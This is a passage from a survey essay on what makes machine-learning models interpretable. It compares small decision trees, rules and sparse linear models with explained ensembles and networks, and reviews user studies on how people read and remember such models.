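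Räz restricts the analysis to models that predict a quantity. When a lender applies a cut-off to the score, debt still has a constant effect on the score but not on the decision, since most increases in debt leave the decision unchanged. Räz also sets aside the vaccination example and the problem of processed features because they are about how a model relates to the world, which is often the main concern for people who have to act on a prediction.

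### The same tree with and without names

In *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues drew on projects in five fields to argue that models are only as interpretable as their features. In one project, child welfare workers decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A sparse linear method with more than 400 available features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers showed the workers how much each feature had contributed. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, even though people had chosen them and written them in ordinary English. One feature was worded "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score if both parents' dates of birth were missing, though an expert could not see how missing dates would protect a child.

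A lending example separates the names from the form. Here is a tree with three leaves:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse.
2. If not, is their debt above 40% of their income? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

Now suppose that an engineer has coded a missed payment as x12 = 1, and has rescaled the debt ratio by subtracting its average of 0.27 and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.27) / 0.10 = 1.3, and the tree now reads:

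1. Is x12 above 0.5? If so, refuse.
2. If not, is x7 above 1.3? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

The two trees give the same result for every applicant and have the same depth, partition, and number of leaves and features. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $18,000 and no missed payments would have an x7 of 1.8.

| Task | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision | Refuse, because debt is 45% of income | Refuse, because x7 is 1.8 |
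| Find a change that leads to approval | Pay off $2,000 of debt | Lower x7 to 1.3 |
| Notice if someone has swapped the answers to question 1 | Easy, since the tree would refuse people for paying on time | Impossible from the tree alone |

Both trees would score perfectly on a simulation test. The difference appears only when the reader has to act on the prediction or check the model against what they know. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) divides interpretability into two parts, that of the model's structure and that of its variables, because a threshold on a transformed variable may mean nothing to the person who has to use it.

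In this example, a key to the codes would solve the problem. Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing such transformations before showing a model to users, and grouping numbers into categories they understand, such as "infant" and "teenager" for ages. A key helps less if x7 is a weighted mixture of 30 entries on the form, because the reader then has to understand the mixture too. In the extreme case, a tree could consist of the single question "is the deep network's score above 0.5?" It would have only two leaves and one feature but be as hard to understand as the network. The number of leaves is therefore meaningful only if people can understand the features.

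A tree's size also depends on the features it uses. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt exceeds their income, and both amounts are spread evenly over the same range. A tree that splits on debt and income separately has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With 25 equal steps, it needs 50 leaves and still gets 1% of applicants wrong. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* judges such a tree no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. If "debt minus income" is a feature, the tree can represent the policy exactly by asking only whether that value is above zero.

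The evidence from child welfare is less clear-cut than the lending example because the researchers did not show the same model to two groups under different names. There were also more than 400 features, which was probably part of the trouble. Zytek and colleagues say the workers faced an overload of data, so defenders of sparsity could reasonably cite the case as support for their view.

### How far form can serve as a target

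Few defenders of small models claim that form alone makes a model understandable. Upadhya and Cohen call trees interpretable only when designers limit both the size of the tree and the number of features. Rudin recommends sparsity for tabular data whose features are already meaningful. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) defines a readable model as one with both interpretable features and a readable function that turns them into a prediction. The defence, then, is that form is necessary but not sufficient, and that it gives designers something to aim at.

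A model must have a limited number of parts for people to simulate all of it, since nobody can simulate millions of parts, however good their names are. The other criteria are not necessary, since people can understand a sparse linear model, which has no if-then rules, hierarchy or partition. Explaining a single prediction may not require a small model either, since Rudin's lender with hundreds of rules can explain a refusal by citing just one.

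Form is a practical design target. An algorithm such as GOSDT may compare huge numbers of trees, and it can count the leaves of each one, but people could not read them all. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for this kind of substitute, and Suh and colleagues call conciseness a reasonable place to start. Guidotti and colleagues say that rules and similar models match how people reason, which would make form a good target. But that is a claim about psychology, and examining a model's form cannot confirm it. These arguments support using leaf counts to search for candidate trees, but claiming that people understand the selected tree still requires a test.

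### What would change each side's mind

Suppose an experimenter built two equally accurate decision trees, one with three leaves and one with 30, and tested how well readers could predict each tree's decisions and find errors planted in it. Some readers would see the features' names and others only codes. Defenders of small models should expect readers who see the names to do clearly better with the small tree. If those readers did just as well with the large one, a penalty on leaves would need another justification, such as fewer data-entry errors. If names made a far larger difference than size, designers would do better to work on the features first.

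Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people performed. One cell might show how much a tree of depth three helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. If smaller trees beat larger ones in nearly every row, for both experts and novices, the number of leaves would be a valid proxy for interpretability by the critics' own standard, and a paper that reported only leaf counts would provide good evidence. If the ranking changed from task to task, each use would need its own test.

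Räz's argument suggests that readers of a linear model should be better at saying how an extra $1,000 of debt changes a score, while readers of a tree should be better at saying which groups of applicants a lender refuses. If readers did better with the same model on both tasks, and on other tasks too, the case for a single scale of interpretability would be much stronger than Räz allows.

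## The case for explaining deep networks and ensembles instead

Some researchers would rather keep the most accurate model, even if nobody can read it, and study it with separate methods. They accept that a small tree is easier to read, but argue that its readers may learn something false about patients or borrowers. Others try to make a deep network itself meet the criteria for interpretability, by giving it sparse weights or named concepts, or by making it resemble a small tree.

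### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), a statistician who helped to develop CART and then turned to random forests, gave the classic statement of this view in *Statistical Modeling*. He described two cultures among people who analyse data. One group assumes that nature produces the data by a formula of a known kind, such as a linear model with noise, and estimates the weights. The other treats nature as a black box and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases well.

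Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He illustrated the A+ with a large tree that predicted delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One of its questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. After presenting the tree, Breiman overheard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can easily trace a vote among 100 trees.

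Breiman did not think these grades forced a choice. He wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." In his view, people use a model to learn how an outcome depends on the features, and reading the model is only one way to do that.

The main example used records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each patient. Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, had an error of 17.4% on held-out patients, only slightly better than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone would survive. Judging by its weights, features 7 and 11 were the most important, but a model with only those two had an error of 22.9%.

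Breiman's random forest had an error of 12.3%. To find out which features it relied on, he shuffled the values of one feature at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for features 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better, because the two are highly correlated and carry much the same information. This also explained why an earlier study had found no stable set of important features, since models that included one of the two tended to leave out the other.

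So the less accurate model was misleading, as Breiman claimed. But the example also supports the case for sparsity. Logistic regression with feature 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 features. The difference in error between that one-feature model and the full forest amounts to about five of the 155 patients. The forest helped find the feature, much as an ensemble can speed up GOSDT's search, but a hospital might not need the forest afterwards.

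Breiman also argued that a single readable model can give a false sense of certainty. Removing a random 2–3% of the cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting linear models fit almost equally well but differ on which features matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. Rudin's advice to let experts pick among such trees is reasonable when they need a tree to use. It is riskier when they want to discover what affects survival, because they may pick the tree that confirms what they already believe.

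### A readable model that fits badly

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used a simulation to show how a simple model can mislead. They took the real records of 14,407 people from a US health survey, with 79 features, and replaced the real outcomes with an invented risk of death. The risk depended only on age and body mass index (BMI):

log-odds of death = line in age + (1 − p) × line in BMI + p × U-shaped curve in BMI

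Lundberg and colleagues made 11 datasets in which the shape of BMI's effect on risk depended on p, which rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At p = 0, BMI had a straight-line effect on the log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. At p = 1, very thin and very heavy people both had a higher risk than people in between. Age could move the log-odds by up to 2 in either direction and BMI by up to 1, so age had the larger range in every dataset.

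On each dataset, Lundberg and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and an ensemble of up to 1,000 boosted trees. They used SHAP to measure how much each model relied on the 77 features unrelated to the invented risk. The ensemble used only age and BMI at every value of p. The linear model began to use irrelevant features once the curve was moderately strong, and relied on them more as p rose. The linear model was more accurate when the relationship was nearly linear, but the ensemble became more accurate as the curve grew stronger. They conclude that the ensemble is preferable even where the two are equally accurate.

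A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose the risk of death is 1 for thin and heavy people and 0 for people of average weight. If the three groups are equally large, the best straight line in BMI is flat, so it predicts the same risk for everyone. Now suppose that thin and heavy people see a doctor three times a year and everyone else goes once. The formula ½ × visits − ½ gives the exact risk for everybody. The formula is simple, but a reader might wrongly conclude from it that seeing a doctor less often would help people live longer.

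The simulation is much weaker evidence against small trees, because Lundberg and colleagues did not test one. A tree can approximate a U-shaped curve with two thresholds, one for low BMI and one for high, so it might not have needed the irrelevant features. The simulated outcomes also had no random noise, unlike those in real medical records. The result is a good reason not to fit a straight line to a curved relationship, but a small tree or a model with one curve per feature would also avoid that mistake.

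### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Lundberg and colleagues define interpretability as understanding how a model uses its features to make predictions. By that definition, the linear model in their simulation did not become harder to interpret as the curve grew stronger, because its weights still showed exactly which irrelevant features it used. Its formula just matched the process that produced the data less closely. Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless call the ensemble more interpretable because of its "connection to the training data".

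Explaining a model's predictions is different from explaining the outcomes it predicts. Finding out why a lender's model refused someone requires examining the model, even if the refusal turns out to have a foolish reason, whereas finding out whether high debt causes people to default requires studying borrowers. The formula based on doctor visits fully explains its own predictions but is a very poor explanation of why people die.

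High accuracy does not settle questions about causes either. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog hosted by UCLA, argues that both of Breiman's cultures only describe data, one with interpretable models and the other with uninterpretable ones. In a comment published with Breiman's article, the statistician D. R. Cox asked how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. The data may include no period when doctors did this, and Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. A model might likewise predict deaths perfectly from the number of doctor visits, then fail once clinics started inviting everyone for a yearly check-up.

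The argument for the complex model is stronger in research, where people want to find patterns that a simple model would miss, than for a refused applicant, who needs to know the model's actual reasons for the decision, good or bad.

### Studying an ensemble through its predictions

People who keep an ensemble need a way to study it. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeExplainer, which calculates exact SHAP values for tree ensembles. Earlier general-purpose methods estimated the values by sampling. For records of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, precise estimates with those methods would have taken almost two days of processor time, and estimating the interactions between pairs of features would have taken more than three years.

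One of the researchers' ensembles predicted deaths with 6,765 trees, far too many to read. They plotted SHAP values for every person in the data and found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. In another test, they used a model to predict how long operations would take and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of how much one room's label contributed to the error showed when it happened. The same kind of plot also revealed a fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

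These discoveries are useful, and nobody had to simulate the model to make them. But a SHAP value is only a share of the credit for a prediction, which contains much less information than a rule. In the lending example, the values of ½ for a missed payment and ½ for high debt might lead the applicant to think that paying off the debt would help, which it would not. The values are correct by their own definition and add up to the prediction, but unlike the lender's rules, they don't show that either fault alone is enough for a refusal. Calculating them exactly removes the sampling error but doesn't add this missing information.

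### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Another approach is to change the network itself. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed tree regularisation, which penalises a network during training if only a large tree can imitate it. The training procedure looks for the network with the lowest value of

error of the network + λ × average path length of the imitating tree

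To calculate the penalty, a program trains a decision tree on the network's own yes-or-no predictions, then counts how many questions the tree asks per case on average. Networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, which requires calculating how each adjustment would change the penalty. This can't be calculated from the tree, because the tree changes in jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the average number of questions from the first network's weights, and used that estimate instead.

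They tested the method on speech recordings and on the records of 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. On the sepsis data, with trees that needed only two to ten decision steps per case, the networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the alternatives. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure. This led to hypotheses about information missing from the records.

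Across the medical tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree disagreed with the network for about one patient in five. This is the problem of faithfulness that Rudin describes. A hospital could reduce it by running both models and warning the doctor whenever they disagree, but the doctor would then have no explanation for those patients. The reported accuracy is also the network's, so a doctor who followed the tree's short paths by hand would not necessarily match it.

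### Sparse weights inside a network

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers that are meant to be readable without a second model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that could still do the task with all other parts frozen at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well.

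One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another task is to decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a high average leads to two closing brackets. If this account is right, the model should wrongly close a long nested list with only one bracket, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 50 give only 0.04, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues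 tried longer lists, and the full model failed as they expected. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, because the explanation correctly predicted an error on new inputs.

However, Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks in this detail, chosen because their circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of work. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also say that freezing parts at their average value is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

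The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading language model. In early experiments, they instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

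Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights people could understand without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

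| Network | Weights explained, on the text used to write the rules | Weights explained, after repeated tests on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only the non-zero weights the researchers sampled. Sparsity clearly helped, since the sparse story model did about six times as well as its dense counterpart on new text. But 85% of the weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable rule. The rules also specify only when a weight matters, so even a weight with a rule may do something nobody has described.

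### Named concepts inside a network

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. First, a network scores an image for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "red bill". A linear model then uses those scores to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. Designers often make the second stage sparse, so that only a few concepts affect each prediction.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, showed that such a model can be sparse and accurate but use the wrong concepts. They compared models on photographs of 200 bird species, which people had labelled with 312 concepts. Two of the models were similarly accurate (76% and 77%) and similarly sparse, with about 14 and 11 of the 312 concepts active for a typical photograph. According to the human labels, 18% of the first model's active concepts were present in the picture, compared with 54% of the second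 model's.

The second model had learned its concepts from the human labels, while the first relied on a general-purpose network that matches images with text. The first model could still identify the bird because a wrong concept can work as a code. If the score for "red bill" happens to be high for one species of blackbird, the linear stage can use it to recognise that species, whatever the colour of its bill. Panousis and Marcos therefore proposed a measure called Clarity, which combines sparsity, accuracy and precision, the share of active concepts that are correct:

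Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A low value for any of the three pulls the whole score down. The first model scores 0.38 and the second 0.72.

They then showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified the image correctly. They call each model's average answer "trust", and it correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and 0.63 with sparsity. These figures seem to rest on only eight models, too few to establish a link between sparsity and trust. Trust is also not the same as understanding. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, so if anything people trusted the less accurate models more, though this could be chance. The study is good evidence that people care whether the concepts are right, but it does not show that they could tell when a model was wrong.

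Even if the concepts are correct, a sparse second stage may not give short explanations, because it can still combine many pieces of evidence in each prediction. In *ConceptTree*, a network scores camera images for concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and a decision tree uses the scores to choose a robot's next action. The study compared the tree with a sparse linear model that used the same concepts and had 96 to 152 non-zero weights in total, depending on the task. The number of weights per possible action is fairer to compare with a single path through the tree. The linear model averaged 16 to 19 weights per action, while the tree's average path had only three to six questions.

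The short paths also made mistakes easier to trace. In one test, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The path showed that the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers changed that score to 1, the tree gave the right action. They did not test whether other people could find such errors. The score came from a deep network, so the path shows which concept the system misjudged but not why.

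## Experiments on which simple models people understand best

Several research groups have measured how well people use small trees, tables, rules and linear models. Most of these experiments compare simple models with one another, so they test the criteria fairly directly. If size matters, for example, a four-leaf tree should be easier to use than an eight-leaf tree that makes the same predictions.

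### Tables, trees and rules

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave business students credit-scoring models in different formats. The students classified applicants, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence, and decision tables gave the best results.

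A decision table lists combinations of conditions and gives a prediction for each. In the kind that did best, exactly one entry fits each case, so the table partitions the cases as a tree does, but without putting questions in an order. This is some evidence against the view that trees are easy to use because their questions form a hierarchy.

Other early comparisons had different results. Subramanian and colleagues found in 1992 that people preferred trees to tables in games. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees more comprehensible than rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported in 2016 that people described parts of a model faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. Vessey suggested in 1991 that the best format depends on the task, with tables better for looking up a single value and trees better for seeing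 how things are related. Huysmans and colleagues added that a model's size affects people's performance, whatever the format.

None of this work showed which properties of a tree make it hard to read. The students in the 2011 experiment also had no earlier experience with any of the formats, so their results might not apply to experts.

### How far down the tree a reader has to go

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, compared classification trees only with each other. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, a subject they chose because everyone already knew it. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other computer specialists.

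The most important factor was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that a reader needs to reach to answer a question. When people classified animals, greater question depth significantly increased their answer times in 13 of 18 comparisons and their ratings of difficulty in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but not when the answer lay near the top of the tree, which suggests that leaves a reader never visits have little effect.

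This suggests that the number of leaves is the wrong measure for someone who wants to follow one prediction. Piltaver and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of leaf depths instead. If each leaf's weight is the share of cases that end there, the sum is the average path length, which Wu and colleagues used as a penalty for networks. For the loan tree, the average is just under two questions, compared with four if every applicant had to answer all four questions.

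Depth made people slower but no less accurate at classifying animals, and they got 98% of those questions right. They got 88% right when asked which features would need to change to put an animal in another class, and 73% when asked to find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot fly. On this last task, experts got 89% right and students 64%, so a study that tests only students may underestimate what experts can do with a tree. However, nearly everyone in this study worked in or studied computing, and the study used only trees small enough to read on a screen.

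Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, isolated the effect of size better by comparing models that make identical predictions. They asked 186 people, most with no military experience, to play a soldier at a checkpoint. Participants watched videos of approaching vehicles and had to decide quickly whether each was a threat. A vehicle with several occupants counted as harmless, while one with a lone driver counted as a threat if it failed to slow down or there was another warning sign, such as an intelligence tip.

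Each participant had three minutes to learn this policy in one of three forms. The short tree stops as soon as the answer is certain, so it has four leaves. The complete tree has all three questions on every path and eight leaves. The risk table has an entry for each of the eight combinations. If all eight are equally common, classifying a vehicle takes an average of 1.75 questions with the short tree and always takes three with the complete tree. Participants then practised until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row.

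| | Short tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trials needed to learn the model | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median time spent studying feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| People who later recalled the model perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The short tree did best on every measure. By Keller and colleagues' own tests, the differences in trials and errors are small or small to medium, although they call all the effects large in their summary. The largest difference is in memory. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table said they had reduced the model to a single sentence, in effect pruning it themselves, compared with one user of the short tree.

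All three models use the same three features, so the experiment tests the effect of the number of questions and leaves, not the number of features. The complete tree is also a weak comparison. Half of its leaves repeat the answer "harmless" for vehicles with several occupants, so GOSDT would never produce it. The experiment is good evidence that useless leaves make a model harder to understand. It doesn't show how much harder a model is to understand when the extra leaves make it more accurate, which is the trade-off designers face.

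The table's poor performance seems to contradict the 2011 result. A likely reason is that Keller and colleagues made people learn the table and act on it under time pressure. Looking up an applicant in a table is a different task from memorising eight unconnected entries, and Vessey's theory implies that the best format for lookup may be poor for memorising.

### New concepts and extra rules

A model can grow in several ways, and a designer who can penalize only one of them needs to know which reduces interpretability most. Lage, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), using rule sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether changing one feature would make a suggested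 recommendation right or wrong.

In separate experiments, the researchers varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 items in each rule's output), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often the relevant conditions appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. For example, a lender might define "recent trouble" as a missed payment or a new account, and write the rule "if there is recent trouble and high debt, refuse".

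| Change to the rule set | Extra time per answer, medicine | Extra time per answer, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five adds about 24. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect of length was clear in only one of the two subject areas. This was food according to the paper's text, but the p-values suggest it was medicine.

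People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used a named concept with a separate definition than when each rule spelled out the full combination. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, since Miller's work on memory suggests that grouping items into chunks helps. But the chunks that help people remember are usually ones they already know, and these concepts were new to the participants. A loan officer who has used the phrase "recent trouble" for years might well be faster with the name.

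The comparison between concepts and lines is not quite fair. According to the longer account in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), every question in the concept experiment required readers to work through all the concepts, whereas they could skip lines unrelated to the alien in question. Part of the difference may therefore be the effect that Piltaver and colleagues found, that effort depends on how much of a model people have to use. The practical advice still holds, because a rule set that depends on many new definitions does force its readers to look them up.

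Designers of rule sets often penalise overlap between rules. Based on their finding on repetition, Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry more about length and new concepts. However, they did not test rules that give one applicant conflicting answers, which is the problem that the partition criterion prevents.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions, which left 367 who could already handle logical rules.

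### Rules against weights

Trees and rules are similar, while sparse linear models differ more from both. Some earlier experiments favoured rules and trees, and others favoured linear models. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules with sparse linear models in 27,600 trials with 340 participants, after excluding another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

One experiment used two small neural networks, each with six input features. One graded wines from chemical measurements, and the other sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each network was approximated by a decision tree of depth two or three, and by a linear model with three or six non-zero weights. Participants saw the tree, the weights, or a random alternation of the two. In 40 trials they predicted the network's answer (the forward task), and in 40 more they tried to reverse the answer by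 changing one feature (the counterfactual task). The explanation was visible in some trials, and participants had to remember it in others.

Neither form was better overall. With the explanation in view, participants who read the tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom answers correctly, and those who read the weights predicted 65.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and following either explanation perfectly would give 90%. For wine, participants working from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is because wine quality depends more linearly on its features. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

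When people had to recall the tree's rules instead of reading them, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Accuracy did not change significantly for people who had seen the weights or the alternation. Interviews with 24 students suggest a reason. Some students who saw the weights ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which features pushed the answer up or down, but those who saw the tree needed to remember the order of the questions and the thresholds. One student, for example, compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

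Keller's participants, by contrast, remembered a tree almost perfectly. Their tree had three yes-or-no questions and no numbers, and they had practised it until they could apply it reliably. Thresholds may therefore be harder to remember than the tree itself, though neither experiment tested this.

Counterfactual questions were harder than forward ones. On the wine data, readers of the weights proposed changes that reversed the network's answer only 43.6% of the time, and readers of the tree only 26.8%. On the mushroom data, the two forms did not differ significantly. The raw percentages exaggerate the gap between the tasks, since a forward question has two possible answers while a counterfactual one requires choosing a feature and an amount. But Lage and colleagues used a yes-or-no version and still found that people were less accurate than on simple prediction and took 9 to 21 seconds longer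 to answer.

The result for wine fits Räz's argument that a linear model makes it easier to see what a change in one feature would do. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had to change the network's answer, and the tree only imitated the network. Suppose the tree has a threshold of 11 for alcohol, and a participant raises a wine's alcohol from 10.8 to 11.1. That participant has read the tree correctly, but the network's answer might not change. Participants who used the tree did make smaller changes than the others.

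Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a simulation of readers, which chooses among seven strategies seen in the interviews by weighing accuracy against time. Its accuracy on the forward task correlated at 0.91 with people's accuracy across 12 conditions. In the simulation, crossing a threshold in the wine tree rarely reversed the network's answer, and larger changes reversed it more often. This suggests that readers' errors came as much from the tree's poor match to the network as from confusion. By the simulation's estimate, about 43% of tree readers' counterfactual answers came from repeating an earlier change, which is quick but often wrong.

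In this experiment, adding a third level of questions to the tree or three weights to the linear model had no significant effect on people's accuracy. This weakens the case for sparsity, although the larger linear model still had only six weights and the analysis did not cover the time people took. In the experiments on animals and aliens, size affected speed much more clearly than accuracy.

### What people prefer and what they can use

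Someone may like a model without being able to use it. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, took formulas that predict loan defaults and fraud, simplified them, and showed 36 people four versions of each. For loan defaults, the versions were:

- a formula that multiplies seven features, each raised to a power such as 1.92 or −1.77
- a "directional rule" that predicts default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on for the other five features
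- a scorecard that gives each condition one to five points and flags anyone with at least 11 out of 17
- a tally that flags anyone who meets at least six of the seven conditions

Comprehension was between 92% and 100% for the formula and its three simplified versions. The questions covered only how a given condition affected the prediction, and they were too easy to reveal any difference between the forms. Participants rated the simplified versions as easier to understand than the formula.

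Preferences differed by profession. The 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and one of the two point systems in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% of cases and a point system in 72%. The sample is small, and these are stated preferences rather than choices made at work, but designers should probably not assume that the format they prefer will suit users.

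The directional rule, which finance professionals liked best, also has a problem that the comprehension questions could not detect. Nobody could simulate it from its wording. It reads like an if-then rule, but instead of checking the conditions one by one, the computer multiplies the values that should be high, divides by those that should be low, and compares the result with a cut-off. A reader cannot tell from the sentence what happens to an applicant who meets five of the seven conditions, but can see this immediately from the tally.

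The tally is clear but less accurate. The shortened formula scored 0.89 on a measure of how well a model identifies the rare defaulters, compared with 0.64 for the directional rule, 0.30 for the tally and 0.10 for random guessing. Participants did not see these scores and might have chosen differently if they had.

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility, which is another kind of preference. They distinguish it from comprehensibility, which they define by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is very easy to apply but implausible.

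In five online experiments, 390 people made almost 3,000 judgements about which of two rules seemed more plausible. The 158 pairs of rules were about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Typically one rule in a pair was short and the other long, and both covered a similar number of cases. There was no sign that participants preferred shorter rules, and for two of the four topics they preferred longer ones.

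Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. But it is not necessarily a mistake. Mushrooms with a white veil and a silky stalk may be poisonous more often than white-veiled mushrooms in general, so someone who knows nothing else about two rules could reasonably guess that the more specific one is more reliable. The researchers had deliberately chosen topics on which participants could not easily judge whether a rule was true.

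Participants in these experiments did not have to apply a rule to a case, so the results are compatible with those of Lage and colleagues. A longer rule could be both slower to use and easier to believe. A hospital that wants doctors to accept a model's advice might therefore choose longer rules, but it would then run the risk Lipton warned about, that explanations can be plausible but misleading.

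### Which criteria hold up

The evidence is strongest for small size, but it mainly shows that people use smaller models faster and learn and remember them more easily. When someone follows a single prediction through a tree, the length of the path matters more than the number of leaves. The number of leaves should matter more to someone who has to learn the whole model, as at the checkpoint. There is much less evidence that larger models lead careful readers to wrong answers, at least up to about ten leaves or rules.

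The evidence for the other criteria is weaker. Using three weights instead of six made no measurable difference, and no experiment varied the number of features in a tree while keeping its shape the same. People did better with rules than with weights on some data and worse on others. The evidence on hierarchy is mixed, since business students did better with tables than with trees, but a short tree worked better than tables at the checkpoint. On partitions, people did better with rule sets, which can overlap, than with rule lists, which cannot. These experiments compared single models, so they did not test the preference for one model over many.

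An experiment with three trees could separate the length of the path from the number of leaves:

| Tree | Leaves | Average questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Small and balanced | 4 | 2 |
| Large and one-sided, with half of the remaining cases leaving at each question | 16 | just under 2 |
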